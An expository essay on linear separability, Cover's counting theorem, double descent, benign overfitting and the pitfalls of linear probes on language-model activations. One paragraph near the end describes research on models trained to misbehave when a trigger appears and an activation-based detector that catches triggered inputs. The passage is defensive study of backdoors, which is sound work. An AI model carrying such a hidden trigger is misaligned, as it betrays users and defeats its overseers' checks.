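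To test whether the second rise occurred only because the model was about to write the earlier results again, Chun and colleagues had it write asterisks in place of those values. The capacity still rose. They saw the same pattern in two other models, and in a task where the model decided from a written description whether an applicant met certain criteria. The steps in all these tasks formed a fixed tree, so it is unclear whether the pattern extends to open-ended reasoning.

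The activations spanned only about ten dimensions throughout, by two different estimates. The model would probably have needed many more dimensions to keep every intermediate result highly separable. So in the image and reasoning experiments, capacity rose without the data spreading over more dimensions, and in the two-layer networks it often rose because the classes became flatter. This evidence about width is indirect, because none of the experiments compared networks with wider and narrower layers.

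### Linked classes

For some classes, a network needs extra width however well it learns its features. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, consider two classes that form rings in three-dimensional space, linked like neighboring links of a chain. They prove that a network cannot make the rings linearly separable, no matter how many layers it has, if no layer has more than three units and every activation function is monotonic (never falling or never rising).

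The proof follows the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through the other. It is 1 or −1 for the two rings, depending on the directions assigned to them. If a plane separated the final images of the rings, each image could shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, so their linking number would be 0. Some layer would therefore have to change it, and none can:

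- Weighted sums that keep all three dimensions preserve the linking number, except perhaps for its sign.
- Weighted sums that lose a dimension flatten the rings into a plane, where linked curves must cross. Two points from opposite classes then coincide, and no later layer can separate them.
- A rising activation never reverses the order of two values. If every coordinate moves gradually from its old value to its new one, two points from different rings can meet only at the end, where they would again coincide for good. Otherwise the curves stay apart throughout, so the linking number is unchanged. A falling activation adds a reflection, which affects only the sign.

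The same argument applies in other dimensions. In the plane, a circle around a point counts as linked with the point, so no ReLU network of width 2 can separate a disc from a ring around it, although the single feature x² + y² separates them.

A network of width 3 can avoid the limit by folding space. For example, the non-monotonic function |u| can bring two distant parts of a ring together. Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in modern networks, can compute this function from a ReLU because |u| = u + 2 max(0, −u). The smooth activation GELU, common in language models, also works because it is non-monotonic, dipping slightly below zero before rising.

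Ren and Lim trained width-3 networks on 6,000 points from two thickened rings, with 30 random starts for each design. Plain ReLU networks did not exceed 92.8% accuracy on held-out points at any depth from 3 to 20 layers. The best GELU networks reached 100% at several depths between 5 and 12 layers. With skip connections, the best ReLU network reached 100% at every depth from 3 to 8 layers, and average accuracy was at least 96.6%.

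The theorem alone does not explain a ceiling near 93%, because it applies to complete rings and a finite sample has no links. A result in *Relocation of compact sets in ℝⁿ by diffeomorphisms and linear separability* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) implies that a width-3 network with the leaky ReLU can make any finite set of labeled points in three dimensions linearly separable. The leaky ReLU is monotonic and shrinks negative values instead of removing them. Training difficulties probably contributed to the ceiling. The plain ReLU networks' average accuracy fell from 84% with 3 layers to 50% with 20, and the GELU networks also did badly at the greatest depths.

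Ren and Lim also looked for links in CIFAR-10 after reducing the images to three dimensions. Deer and dogs appeared linked, while frogs and ships mostly did not. In networks without skip connections, the best non-monotonic activation beat the best monotonic one by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs and by 0.1 points on frogs and ships. They describe this evidence as correlational, and links in a three-dimensional projection need not exist among the original images.

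### One more dimension

Extra width removes the obstacle without any folding. Yang and colleagues use two rings of radius 2. The first lies in the plane z = 0 with its center at (−1, 0, 0), and the second lies in the plane y = 0 with its center at (1, 0, 0). A fourth coordinate that is low on one ring and high on the other lifts them apart. One that works is

g = y² − z² − x(x² + y² + z² − 3).

On the first ring, z = 0 and x² + y² = 3 − 2x, so g simplifies to (x − 1)² + 2, which is at least 2. On the second ring, g simplifies to −(x + 1)² − 2, which is at most −2. The hyperplane g = 0 in four dimensions therefore separates the rings.

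No quadratic coordinate could separate these rings. They cross the x-axis at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and alternate between the classes, so a polynomial that separates them must change sign three times along that axis, and a quadratic can change sign at most twice. The full quadratic lift therefore fails even with ten features, while the three original coordinates, a constant and g separate the rings with only five.

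The network has to learn such a coordinate itself. Yang and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of four units each and the monotonic activation ELU. It mapped the two rings to curves in a plane that can be separated by a straight line. They published a picture of the result and the weights, but no accuracy figure or comparison with a width-3 network. By Ren and Lim's theorem, the same design with three units per layer could not separate the complete rings.

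Yang and colleagues also prove that, for any finite number of bounded, closed sets in n dimensions that do not overlap, some network of width n + 1, one more than the input dimension, makes the sets linearly separable using the leaky ReLU or ELU. Under Cover's theorem, an extra dimension adds only two points to the capacity. It can do much more here because the network's features can be chosen to suit the classes. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not limit the number of layers or guarantee that training will find those weights.

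## Why separating the training set does not guarantee good predictions

Networks that learned random labels for their training images did no better than guessing on new images. In 1964, Cover studied this gap between fitting and prediction for a single linear classifier by asking how many examples it takes to determine the class of a new point.

### Points that the training set leaves open

A new point is ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training set puts it in the positive class and another puts it in the negative class. The proof of the counting theorem already contains the probability of this. A new point y can take either label exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through y, and C(N,d−1) of the C(N,d) separable dichotomies have such a hyperplane. If all separable dichotomies are equally likely, and y is in general position with the training points, y is ambiguous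 with probability

C(N,d−1) / C(N,d).

For N points on a line with a free threshold, a new point between two neighbors is ambiguous only if the label changes between them. This happens in 2 of the 2N separable labelings, a fraction of 1/N.

The limit for large d follows from the binomial sums. The sum for C(N,d) has one more term than the sum for C(N,d−1), and this last term is the largest if N is above 2d. If N = βd with β > 2, each term near the end of the sum is about 1/(β−1) times the next, so these terms form an approximate geometric series. Removing the last term leaves about 1/(β−1) of the sum, so the probability of ambiguity tends to 1/(β−1), which is one half at three points per weight. If β is 2 or less, the last term is a negligible part of the sum, and the probability of ambiguity tends to one.

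| Training points, d = 10 | Random labels separable | New point ambiguous | Large-d limit for the same N/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 39% | 50% |
| 40 | 0.05% | 28% | 33% |
| 110 | under 1 in 10^20 | 9% | 10% |

Cover pointed out that ambiguity remains common long after separation by chance has become rare. Reducing ambiguity to 1% takes about 101 training points per weight.

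Whether an unambiguous prediction is correct depends on how the labels were generated. If they are coin flips, the prediction is wrong half the time. If a hyperplane generated them, only ambiguous points can be misclassified.

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* proves that a new point outside the span of the training data is ambiguous however large the training set is. One example is a document containing a word that never occurred in training. Such a point has a component perpendicular to every training vector, and adding a multiple of that component to w can change the point's score by any amount without changing the training scores. If the training points and the new point all lie in the same r-dimensional subspace, r replaces d in the formula. Data in a 20-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space therefore need about 60 examples, rather than 3,000,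 before half of new points are unambiguous.

Cover's calculation counts every separable labeling equally and does not distinguish between separating hyperplanes. It does not account for how examples of real categories cluster together, or for the tendency of training to place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Most later explanations of good predictions rely on one or both of these properties.

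### The half-the-sample rule

The 37steps post on the curse of dimensionality comes from Robert Duin, a pattern-recognition researcher at Delft University of Technology. Duin taught the rule of using at most half as many features as training objects, and he used to illustrate the argument for it with 100 training objects in 100 dimensions. A single hyperplane contains all 100 objects, and tilting it slightly puts each one on the side its label requires, even if the labels are random. He later dropped this argument because real labels are not random.

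If a hyperplane in d dimensions separates far more than 2d points, the labels are almost certainly not random. Separating fewer points is only weak evidence of good predictions, because random labels would often have been separable too, but it is not evidence of bad predictions.

Duin is mistaken in making the same objection to VC theory, which does not assume equally likely labelings. Its guarantees hold for every distribution of labeled data, and they require such large samples because they have to cover the worst one.

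### Double descent

Duin had also published measurements that conflict with the rule. As the number of features grows, the test error of some classifiers first falls, then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model can first fit its training set perfectly, and then falls again. Physicists derived such curves for linear classifiers around 1990, and Duin found them in real data in 2000. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues later named the pattern double descent, and *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a 2019 forum post, mistakenly credits them with discovering it.

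A simple example shows the whole curve. Take 200 training examples, half from each class, with independent normal features of standard deviation 1. Each feature has mean +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, so every added feature carries a little information. Least squares chooses the weights that bring the scores closest to the labels +1 and −1. If many weight vectors fit all labels exactly, it takes the shortest. Let r = d/N. For large samples, the test error is

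Φ( −2√(r(1−r)/3) ) for r < 1, and Φ( −2√((r−1)/3) ) for r > 1.

A simpler method reverses the sign of every negative example and uses the average of all the resulting vectors as w. Its error is Φ(−2√(r/3)).

| Features, N = 200 | Error of least squares | Error of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 36% |
| 50 | 31% | 28% |
| 100 | 28% | 21% |
| 150 | 31% | 16% |
| 180 | 36% | 14% |
| 200 | close to 50% | 12% |
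| 220 | 36% | 11% |
| 250 | 28% | 10% |
| 400 | 12% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

Below the peak, least squares predicts best with 100 features, half the sample size. The rule of thumb therefore holds for this classifier when d is below N. But 250 features work as well as 100, and 400 work much better.

At 200 features, only one weight vector fits all the labels, and it is usually very long because it has to reproduce every accident of the sample. With more features there are many solutions, and the shortest one depends less on these accidents. Even adding 200 features of pure noise to the 200 informative ones lowers the error from close to 50% to 24%. Marina Skurichina and Duin observed this effect in experiments.

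Averaging has no peak on the same data, so high dimension alone does not cause one. Averaging does well here because the features are independent and have equal variance, but correlated features would put it at a disadvantage. The least squares peak is at 200 features rather than at Cover's threshold of 100, where a hyperplane has an even chance of separating random labels of 200 points. Least squares needs 200 features to fit the labels exactly because it has to match the values +1 and −1, not just their signs.

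### Separability when labels carry information

Cover's threshold of two points per weight assumes that the labels are independent of the features. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the exact threshold for a case in which the labels depend on the features. Logistic regression gives an input x the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) of being in the positive class, and w is estimated by maximizing the probability of the observed labels. If a hyperplane separates the data, a linear classifier can label every training point correctly, but this estimate of w does not exist, because lengthening a separating w always makes the observed labels more probable.

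Suppose the features are normal, the classes are balanced and the labels follow a logistic model. Let V be the feature along the true direction, with its sign reversed for negative examples, and let Z be an independent standard normal variable. For large samples, the data are separable if d/N is above

h = min over t of E[ (tV − Z)₊² ],

where (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. This resembles the integral behind Gardner's margin formula. The weight on the true direction puts many points on the correct side, and h measures how much the other weights must still correct. Without any signal, the best t is zero and h is ½, which is Cover's result. With a very strong signal, V is almost always positive, so a large negative t brings h close to zero.

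If the best possible classifier is right 78% of the time, h is about 0.345, which puts the threshold at about 2.9 examples per weight. At 90%, the threshold is about 5.7 examples per weight. With 1,000 weights and 2,500 examples, a hyperplane would almost certainly separate the labels in the 78% case but would almost never separate random labels. The separating hyperplane fits even the training labels that contradict the best rule, yet no classifier can exceed 78% accuracy on new examples.

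Unequal classes also make the data easier to separate, even when the features predict nothing about the labels. If 90% of labels are positive and the features are uninformative, the threshold for separability is d/N = 0.255, or 3.9 points per weight. Candès and Sur simulated 4,000 examples, with 50 runs for each setting, and found that the data were never separable when d/N was below 0.24 and always separable when it was above 0.28.

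*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to many other models of two-class data and a wider family of feature distributions. According to *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, Bruckstein and Cover conjectured in 1985 that dependence between labels and features never lowers the probability of separability below Cover's value.

### Which separating hyperplane training finds

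Hyperplanes that separate the same training set can have very different test errors. *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney, 2020) reports that, as models grow, the test errors of nearly all such separators cluster around one value, which is far below the error of the worst ones.

Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, proved the clustering for two kinds of random data when there are few points per weight. They found that if the distance between the classes stays fixed as the dimension grows, almost all separating hyperplanes predict poorly, but standard training methods find hyperplanes that predict much better than the typical one. The earlier analysis reached a different conclusion because it implicitly required that distance to grow with the dimension.

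For example, suppose two normal clouds with standard deviation 1 are centered on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 2 from it, and we take 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions. The best possible error is 2.3%. By Chen and El Alaoui's equations, a hyperplane drawn at random from all those that separate the examples has an error of about 40%. The shortest weight vector that fits the labels exactly has an error of about 16%.

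The reason is the direction of the weight vector w. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts at or near zero and adds multiples of the training vectors, so w stays close to the 100-dimensional space they span. A randomly chosen separator has most of its length in the other 900 dimensions, which the training data do not constrain. When N/d is small, the cosine of the angle between w and the true direction is proportional to N/d for a typical separator but to √(N/d) for the shortest one, so the shortest separator's advantage grows as features are added.

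On separable data, gradient descent for logistic regression gradually turns w toward the direction that gives the maximum margin, although the training objective has no explicit term for the margin. Researchers call this kind of effect implicit regularization. Chen and El Alaoui found that both this method and one based on linear programming had lower test error than the typical separator over a large range of settings.

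### Fitting wrong labels without harm

A classifier can even fit incorrect training labels and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. Take 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, again from two normal clouds, with each center √30 from the origin, and give 10 of the examples the wrong label. Let w be the sum of the examples, with the sign reversed for those labeled negative.

A mislabeled example contributes about 10,000 to its own score in favor of its wrong label, because that is the squared length of its noise. The other examples shift the score toward the true class by 80 · 30 = 2,400, since 90 of the labels are right and 10 are wrong. The remaining terms vary by only about 1,100, so the classifier almost certainly gives the example its wrong label. The classifier therefore fits all 100 labels, yet its error on new, correctly labeled points is only 1.4%, because each wrong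 label mainly affects a direction of its own that is nearly perpendicular to any new point.

If the centers are at distance 2 instead of √30, the same procedure again fits all 100 labels, but the test error is 38%. Without the wrong labels it would still be 35%, so the main cause is that the signal is too weak for 100 examples in so many dimensions. Training accuracy is perfect in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

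A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, fits its training set perfectly. If a tenth of the training labels are wrong, it repeats a wrong label about a tenth of the time, however much data it has. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) argues that averaging many classifiers that each fit the data can prevent this, because a wrong label then affects only a small area around its point.

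### Features and readout in neural networks

In a neural network, good predictions depend on both the features and the final hyperplane. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, measured the two separately during training. They assessed the features by their critical dimension, which is the number of random dimensions needed to keep the classes separable and is lower for better features. They assessed the final layer, or readout, by comparing the network's accuracy with that of a separate linear classifier trained on the same features.

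The first experiments studied grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but predicts new examples well only much later. The tasks included addition modulo 113 and finding the parity of three unknown bits among 40. The critical dimension was falling all along, and roughly 5% to 50% of its total decrease on test examples came before test accuracy jumped. This contradicts an earlier theory that the features stay almost fixed until the jump. Meanwhile, the readout's updates suited the training examples better than the test examples. This bias was generally strongest after training accuracy reached 100% and before test accuracy rose.

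Chou and colleagues also examined double descent over training time, where test accuracy falls and then recovers. In their example, some training labels were wrong. While test accuracy fell, the features deteriorated, and the separate linear classifier did better than the network's own readout. During the recovery, the wrong labels increasingly drove the readout's updates. Both effects disappeared without the wrong labels.

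This is strong evidence that label noise caused the effect in that network, but label noise does not explain every kind of double descent. The least-squares example above has a peak even though its features are fixed and none of its labels are wrong. The study also does not measure how often readouts lag behind features in ordinary training, since researchers usually produce grokking and double descent with unusual settings. One reported case of grokking on handwritten digits disappeared when Chou and colleagues used normal starting weights and more than 1,000 training images.

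### What remains of the warning

When d exceeds N, limits on the size of the weights can explain good predictions, but the number of weights cannot. According to *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7* (van Erven, 2026), the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to d for linear classifiers in general, but only with ln(2d) for linear regression with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights. This logarithm less than doubles when d rises from a thousand to a million.

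A similar guarantee exists for maximum-margin classifiers. Suppose every input has length at most R, and some hyperplane through the origin separates all inputs, including future ones, with margin m. The expected test error is then at most

(R/m)² / N.

*Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) gives the bound as R²B²/N, where B = 1/m, and credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with proving the underlying result in 1974. (The paper prints the condition as a score of at least 0 on the correct side, which w = 0 would satisfy. It should be at least 1.) The proof leaves out each training example in turn, trains on the rest and tests the classifier on the one left out. The total number of mistakes is at most (R/m)², wherever the points are. The proof uses probability only at the end, where it assumes the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so that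 a left-out example can stand in for a new one.

With R = 1 and a margin of 0.1, 10,000 examples guarantee an expected error of at most 1% in any number of dimensions. The guarantee holds only if the labels follow the features closely enough to allow a wide margin, new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and the training method finds the wide-margin hyperplane. It does not apply to new inputs with components that were absent from the training data, and the class of such inputs may be ambiguous.

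These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the benign example, a tenth of the labels are wrong, so no hyperplane has a positive margin on every labeled point. The classifier still errs on only 1.4% of new points with correct labels.

A wide margin on the training set can also mislead, because even random labels allow one when there are few points per weight. By Gardner's formula, random labels at 0.2 points per weight can have a margin of κ = 2, or 6.3% of the points' length in 1,000 dimensions. Substituting this margin into the bound gives 1.25, which guarantees nothing. For random labels, the result is above 1 at any number of points per weight, so the bound can guarantee something about new points only if the margin is wider than random labels would typically allow.

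## Linear probes and separability by chance

To learn what a neural network represents internally, researchers often train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its activations without changing the network. For example, to test whether a language model represents that a statement is false, they run the model on many labeled statements, record one layer's activations at the last word, and look for a hyperplane that separates the true statements from the false ones. High accuracy is meant to show that the layer carries this information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But a layer with thousands of units gives the probe thousands of weights, and a hyperplane with that many weights can also separate statements whose labels have nothing to do with the activations.

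### How much a probe can fit by chance

Take a layer of width 4,096. With a threshold, the probe has d = 4,097 weights. If the activations are in general position and the labels are coin flips, the counting theorem gives the following:

- With 4,000 examples, every labeling is separable.
- With 6,000 examples, fewer than one labeling in 10^170 is inseparable.
- With 8,194 examples, half of all labelings are separable.
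- With 10,000 examples, fewer than one labeling in 10^70 is separable.

Perfect training accuracy on 4,000 examples is therefore no evidence that the labels are related to the activations, because a probe could fit any labels on that many examples. Perfect accuracy on 10,000 examples is overwhelming evidence of some relation, provided the classes are about equally common. If only a tenth of the examples are positive, the threshold rises to about 3.9 points per weight, or 16,000 examples, and a perfect fit to 10,000 is again no evidence of a relation.

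These figures are lower if the activations span fewer dimensions than the layer has units. If they span 1,999 dimensions, d is 2,000, and a random labeling of 4,000 examples has only a 50% chance of being separable.

Real activations rarely have such a sharp limit. More often they vary a lot in a few directions and slightly in all the others. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found that very few directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. This coincided with very large activations in a few units, up to about 8,000 in one Qwen model, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. Such low effective rank doesn't change Cover's count, because a hyperplane can still use the low-variance directions. But using them takes large weights, so a probe that penalizes large weights can fit fewer random labels than the count allows. Rescaling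 every unit to the same variance, a common first step in probing, partly removes this restriction.

### Separability in practice

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often real probing data are linearly separable. They used six text datasets with binary labels, such as sarcastic or sincere, and tested 28 layers on each. For each combination, they fitted a linear classifier to the training set with almost no regularization. The classifier made no training errors in 152 of 168 cases (90.5%). The number of separable layers per dataset ranged from 22 to all 28.

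They describe the test as a diagnostic signal rather than a certificate, because the optimizer did not always converge. It may have missed some separating hyperplanes, but any hyperplane with no training errors proves that the data are separable, so the true share is at least 90.5%.

The labels in this test were real, so some of the separability may reflect what the layers represent, but separability alone cannot show how much. The classes were separable in 26 of 28 layers on both Cities, a dataset of statements about cities, and HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. But when Gao and colleagues tested tuned probes on new examples, using the best layer of each of six models, accuracy was about 99% to 100% on Cities and 74% to 79% on HateXplain.

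### Choosing which neurons to use

Cover's count assumes a fixed list of measurements, but researchers often search for the few neurons that best reflect a concept. This search makes separation by chance more likely. One neuron with a free threshold has two weights, so it can produce 20 of the 1,024 labelings of ten examples, or 2%. Among 4,096 neurons with unrelated activations, about 80 will separate ten randomly labeled examples perfectly. A neuron chosen in advance has an even chance of separating 4 randomly labeled examples, while the best of 4,096 has an even chance of separating about 17.

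Xu and colleagues studied the general case in December 2025, with their perceptron that picks the best fraction ρ of its n inputs after seeing the labels. With random labels and large n, the outcome depends on the number of points per available input:

- Below ρ, every choice of inputs allows a perfect separation.
- Between ρ and 2ρ, a typical choice still does.
- Above 2ρ, a typical choice fails, but an exponentially large number of choices succeed.
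- Above a further limit, no choice succeeds.

Xu and colleagues calculated the final limit with a non-rigorous method like Gardner's. The result is approximate because one of the method's assumptions fails above 2ρ, but their experiments support the main conclusion without that assumption. A simple search that added one input at a time, with 64 to 256 inputs available, also separated more than 2ρ points per available input, though it could not find solutions beyond about 1.5 with the computing power they had.

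Cover's formula gives a rigorous upper bound on how many randomly labeled points a probe can separate when it selects which inputs to use. The expected number of subsets that separate the points is the number of possible subsets times the probability that a given subset does so. When a tenth of the inputs are selected (ρ = 0.1), this expected number tends to zero above about 0.93 points per available input. With 4,096 neurons, a random tenth can separate about 820 randomly labeled examples, and the best tenth can separate more than that but no more than about 3,800. Judging a probe that uses 410 selected neurons by its 410 weights alone can therefore understate how many random labels it can fit.

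### Held-out data and shuffled labels

Testing a probe on held-out examples rules out pure memorization, because a probe that has only memorized random labels does no better than guessing on new examples.

But the new examples must be independent of the old ones. If a dataset has several statements about the same person, a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set, and a probe can score well by recognizing the person. Gao and colleagues repeated two of their comparisons with all items on the same subject kept together. On one dataset, CounterFact, their probes' accuracy did not fall, so the probes had not relied on this overlap. But the probes' average lead over a more complex method shrank from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01.

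Another check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Its training accuracy then shows how much it can fit by chance, with no need to assume general position. Its accuracy on new examples should fall to the level of guessing. If it does not, information has probably leaked from the test set. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this check for a three-way classification on 13 language models. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones.

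Shuffling labels can also show how much picking the best layer inflates a probe's score. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. It measured the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. The true labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the probes had found a real signal, but a best-layer score of 0.6 would have been weak evidence of one.

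The paper concludes that its probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure in the activations. Its shuffling test can rule out chance, but not a misleading correlation. If correct answers tended to follow shorter questions, for example, a probe could rely on question length. Shuffling would destroy the link between length and the labels as thoroughly as any other, so the test would not reveal the problem.

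### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for probes that memorize which label each word usually takes. Probes for parts of speech had reached high accuracy on new sentences, but they could have done this by memorization, because most words in those sentences also occurred in the training set. In the control task, every distinct word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can predict the labels only by identifying each word and remembering its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

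They tested a linear probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer on ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they used an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
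| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels on the first layer, and the hidden-layer probe learned 92.8%. Accuracy was almost the same on the untrained network as on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was much higher on the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognizing individual words there.

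Selectivity also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same control label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the language model's weights were random. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

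Low selectivity is hard to interpret when the probed property is the identity of the word. Li and Subramani trained probes to find a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", in 25 models. In early layers, accuracy was 80% to 100% and selectivity was near zero. They attribute the high accuracy mostly to surface correlations, but a layer that encodes word identity perfectly also makes the control task easy, so low selectivity does not show that the information is missing. For grammatical endings, where many words share a label, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6.

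A control task works best when it preserves the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a model's activations at different positions in a text. Because success rates differed between positions, a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control. If the suspected shortcut is vocabulary, a classifier given only word counts can serve as the baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) required its probes to beat such a classifier by ten percentage points.

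### Regularization and measures without training

Regularization limits how closely a probe can fit its training set, usually by penalizing large weights. Some restriction is necessary on separable data, because logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution there. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using a separate validation set. This raised accuracy on new examples by an average of 3.5 percentage points across all layers, compared with a fixed penalty.

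The tuned penalty also made the probe's direction less dependent on the sample. Across repeated runs that each dropped a fifth of the training examples, the typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. Hewitt and Liang raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 by limiting the rank of its weight matrix to 10, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. For probes with hidden layers, however, dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

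Regularization makes chance fits less likely, but it cannot tell whether a reliable pattern is the intended one.

Manifold capacity, which Chun and colleagues used to follow a model's reasoning, doesn't require training a probe, so there is no penalty to tune and no need to split the data into training and test sets. But it still needs a baseline. For 256 perpendicular activation vectors, every labeling into two classes has a critical dimension of 128 and therefore a capacity of 2/128, or about 0.016. Capacity is evidence of a relation between labels and activations only if it is higher than the capacity for shuffled labels, and a misleading correlation can raise it as easily as a genuine one.

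### Perfect probes for the wrong property

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, June 2026) shows how a probe can pass most of these tests without establishing what it seems to. The researchers asked whether a language model has separate internal representations for three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws necessary conclusions from premises, induction generalizes from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. They took 250 questions for each kind from a different existing dataset: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction.

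They gave all 750 questions to Qwen3-14B and recorded its activations at the last word of each question. The model has 5,120 units per layer, far more than the number of questions, so training accuracy would have been meaningless. But they used regularized probes and tested them on held-out questions, where accuracy was 100% at layer 32 of 40. None of 5,000 random reassignments of the labels did as well. Geometric measures that required no probe also showed three clearly separate groups of activations.

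The labels, however, matched the source datasets exactly. A probe that recognized LogiQA's style would score just as well as one that recognized deduction. Sahoo and colleagues examined this with four controls:

- A probe for the source dataset also reached 100%. This was inevitable, because its labels were the same.
- A classifier that saw only the number of answer options reached 33.3%, which is no better than guessing. This figure is puzzling. Only αNLI has two options instead of four, so such a classifier should identify all of its questions and guess half of the others correctly, for a total of 67%.
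- Between the two datasets with four options, the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options could not be the only cue.
- After they subtracted everything that the source, the number of options and the length of the response could predict linearly, accuracy fell to about 33.5%.

The last result does not prove that the separation came entirely from format, although Sahoo and colleagues regard it as proof. Subtracting the effect of the source moves the average activations of the three groups almost onto the same point. Logistic regression cannot separate groups whose averages coincide, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may have removed genuine signal and suggest subtracting only the effects of the number of options and the length in future work.

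They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description was of the intended kind in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in largely the same way throughout. But if the figure covers all 750 questions, it is about five standard errors above chance, so the match was weak but probably real.

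They tested whether the directions between the groups causally affect what the model does. They added the direction from one group's average to another's to the activations while the model answered questions it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives p = 6/21 = 0.286. The test used at most 15 questions, so each answer counted for about seven percentage points, and only a very large effect would have been detectable.

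The study therefore shows that perfect accuracy on held-out data was no evidence of separate representations for different kinds of reasoning, since dataset style explains the result equally well. It does not rule such representations out. More questions from the same sources would not have helped to tell the two explanations apart. Sahoo and colleagues recommend datasets in which all three kinds of reasoning share the same format and vocabulary. Testing each probe on a second dataset for the same kind of reasoning would also help.

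### What a sound probe establishes

If a probe predicts a property well on independent examples, beats the relevant controls and keeps working when the format changes, the layer contains information about that property that a weighted sum of its activations can recover. This conclusion holds only for inputs like those tested. A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent. For example, a layer can encode two features in such a way that no hyperplane separates the examples by the features' XOR, even though a small nonlinear network could.

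Information that a probe can read from a network can be useful by itself. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider probes valuable for detection and auditing. They describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. The detector was the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. It scored a triggered input above an ordinary one over 99% of the time. Chance separability is a minor concern here, because the prompts used to compute this difference can be unrelated to the trigger.

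A probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Testing that requires an intervention, such as adding the probe's direction w to the activations x and observing whether the model's behavior changes as predicted. The outcome has to be measured independently of the probe, because moving x far enough along w gives the probe's score w·x any desired value. Gao and colleagues could therefore push their probe's output to 0.9999 in every case. They recognized that this was guaranteed and had another language model judge the resulting texts. A consistent change in behavior is evidence that the direction influences the model, but Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention can also change behavior through unintended pathways.
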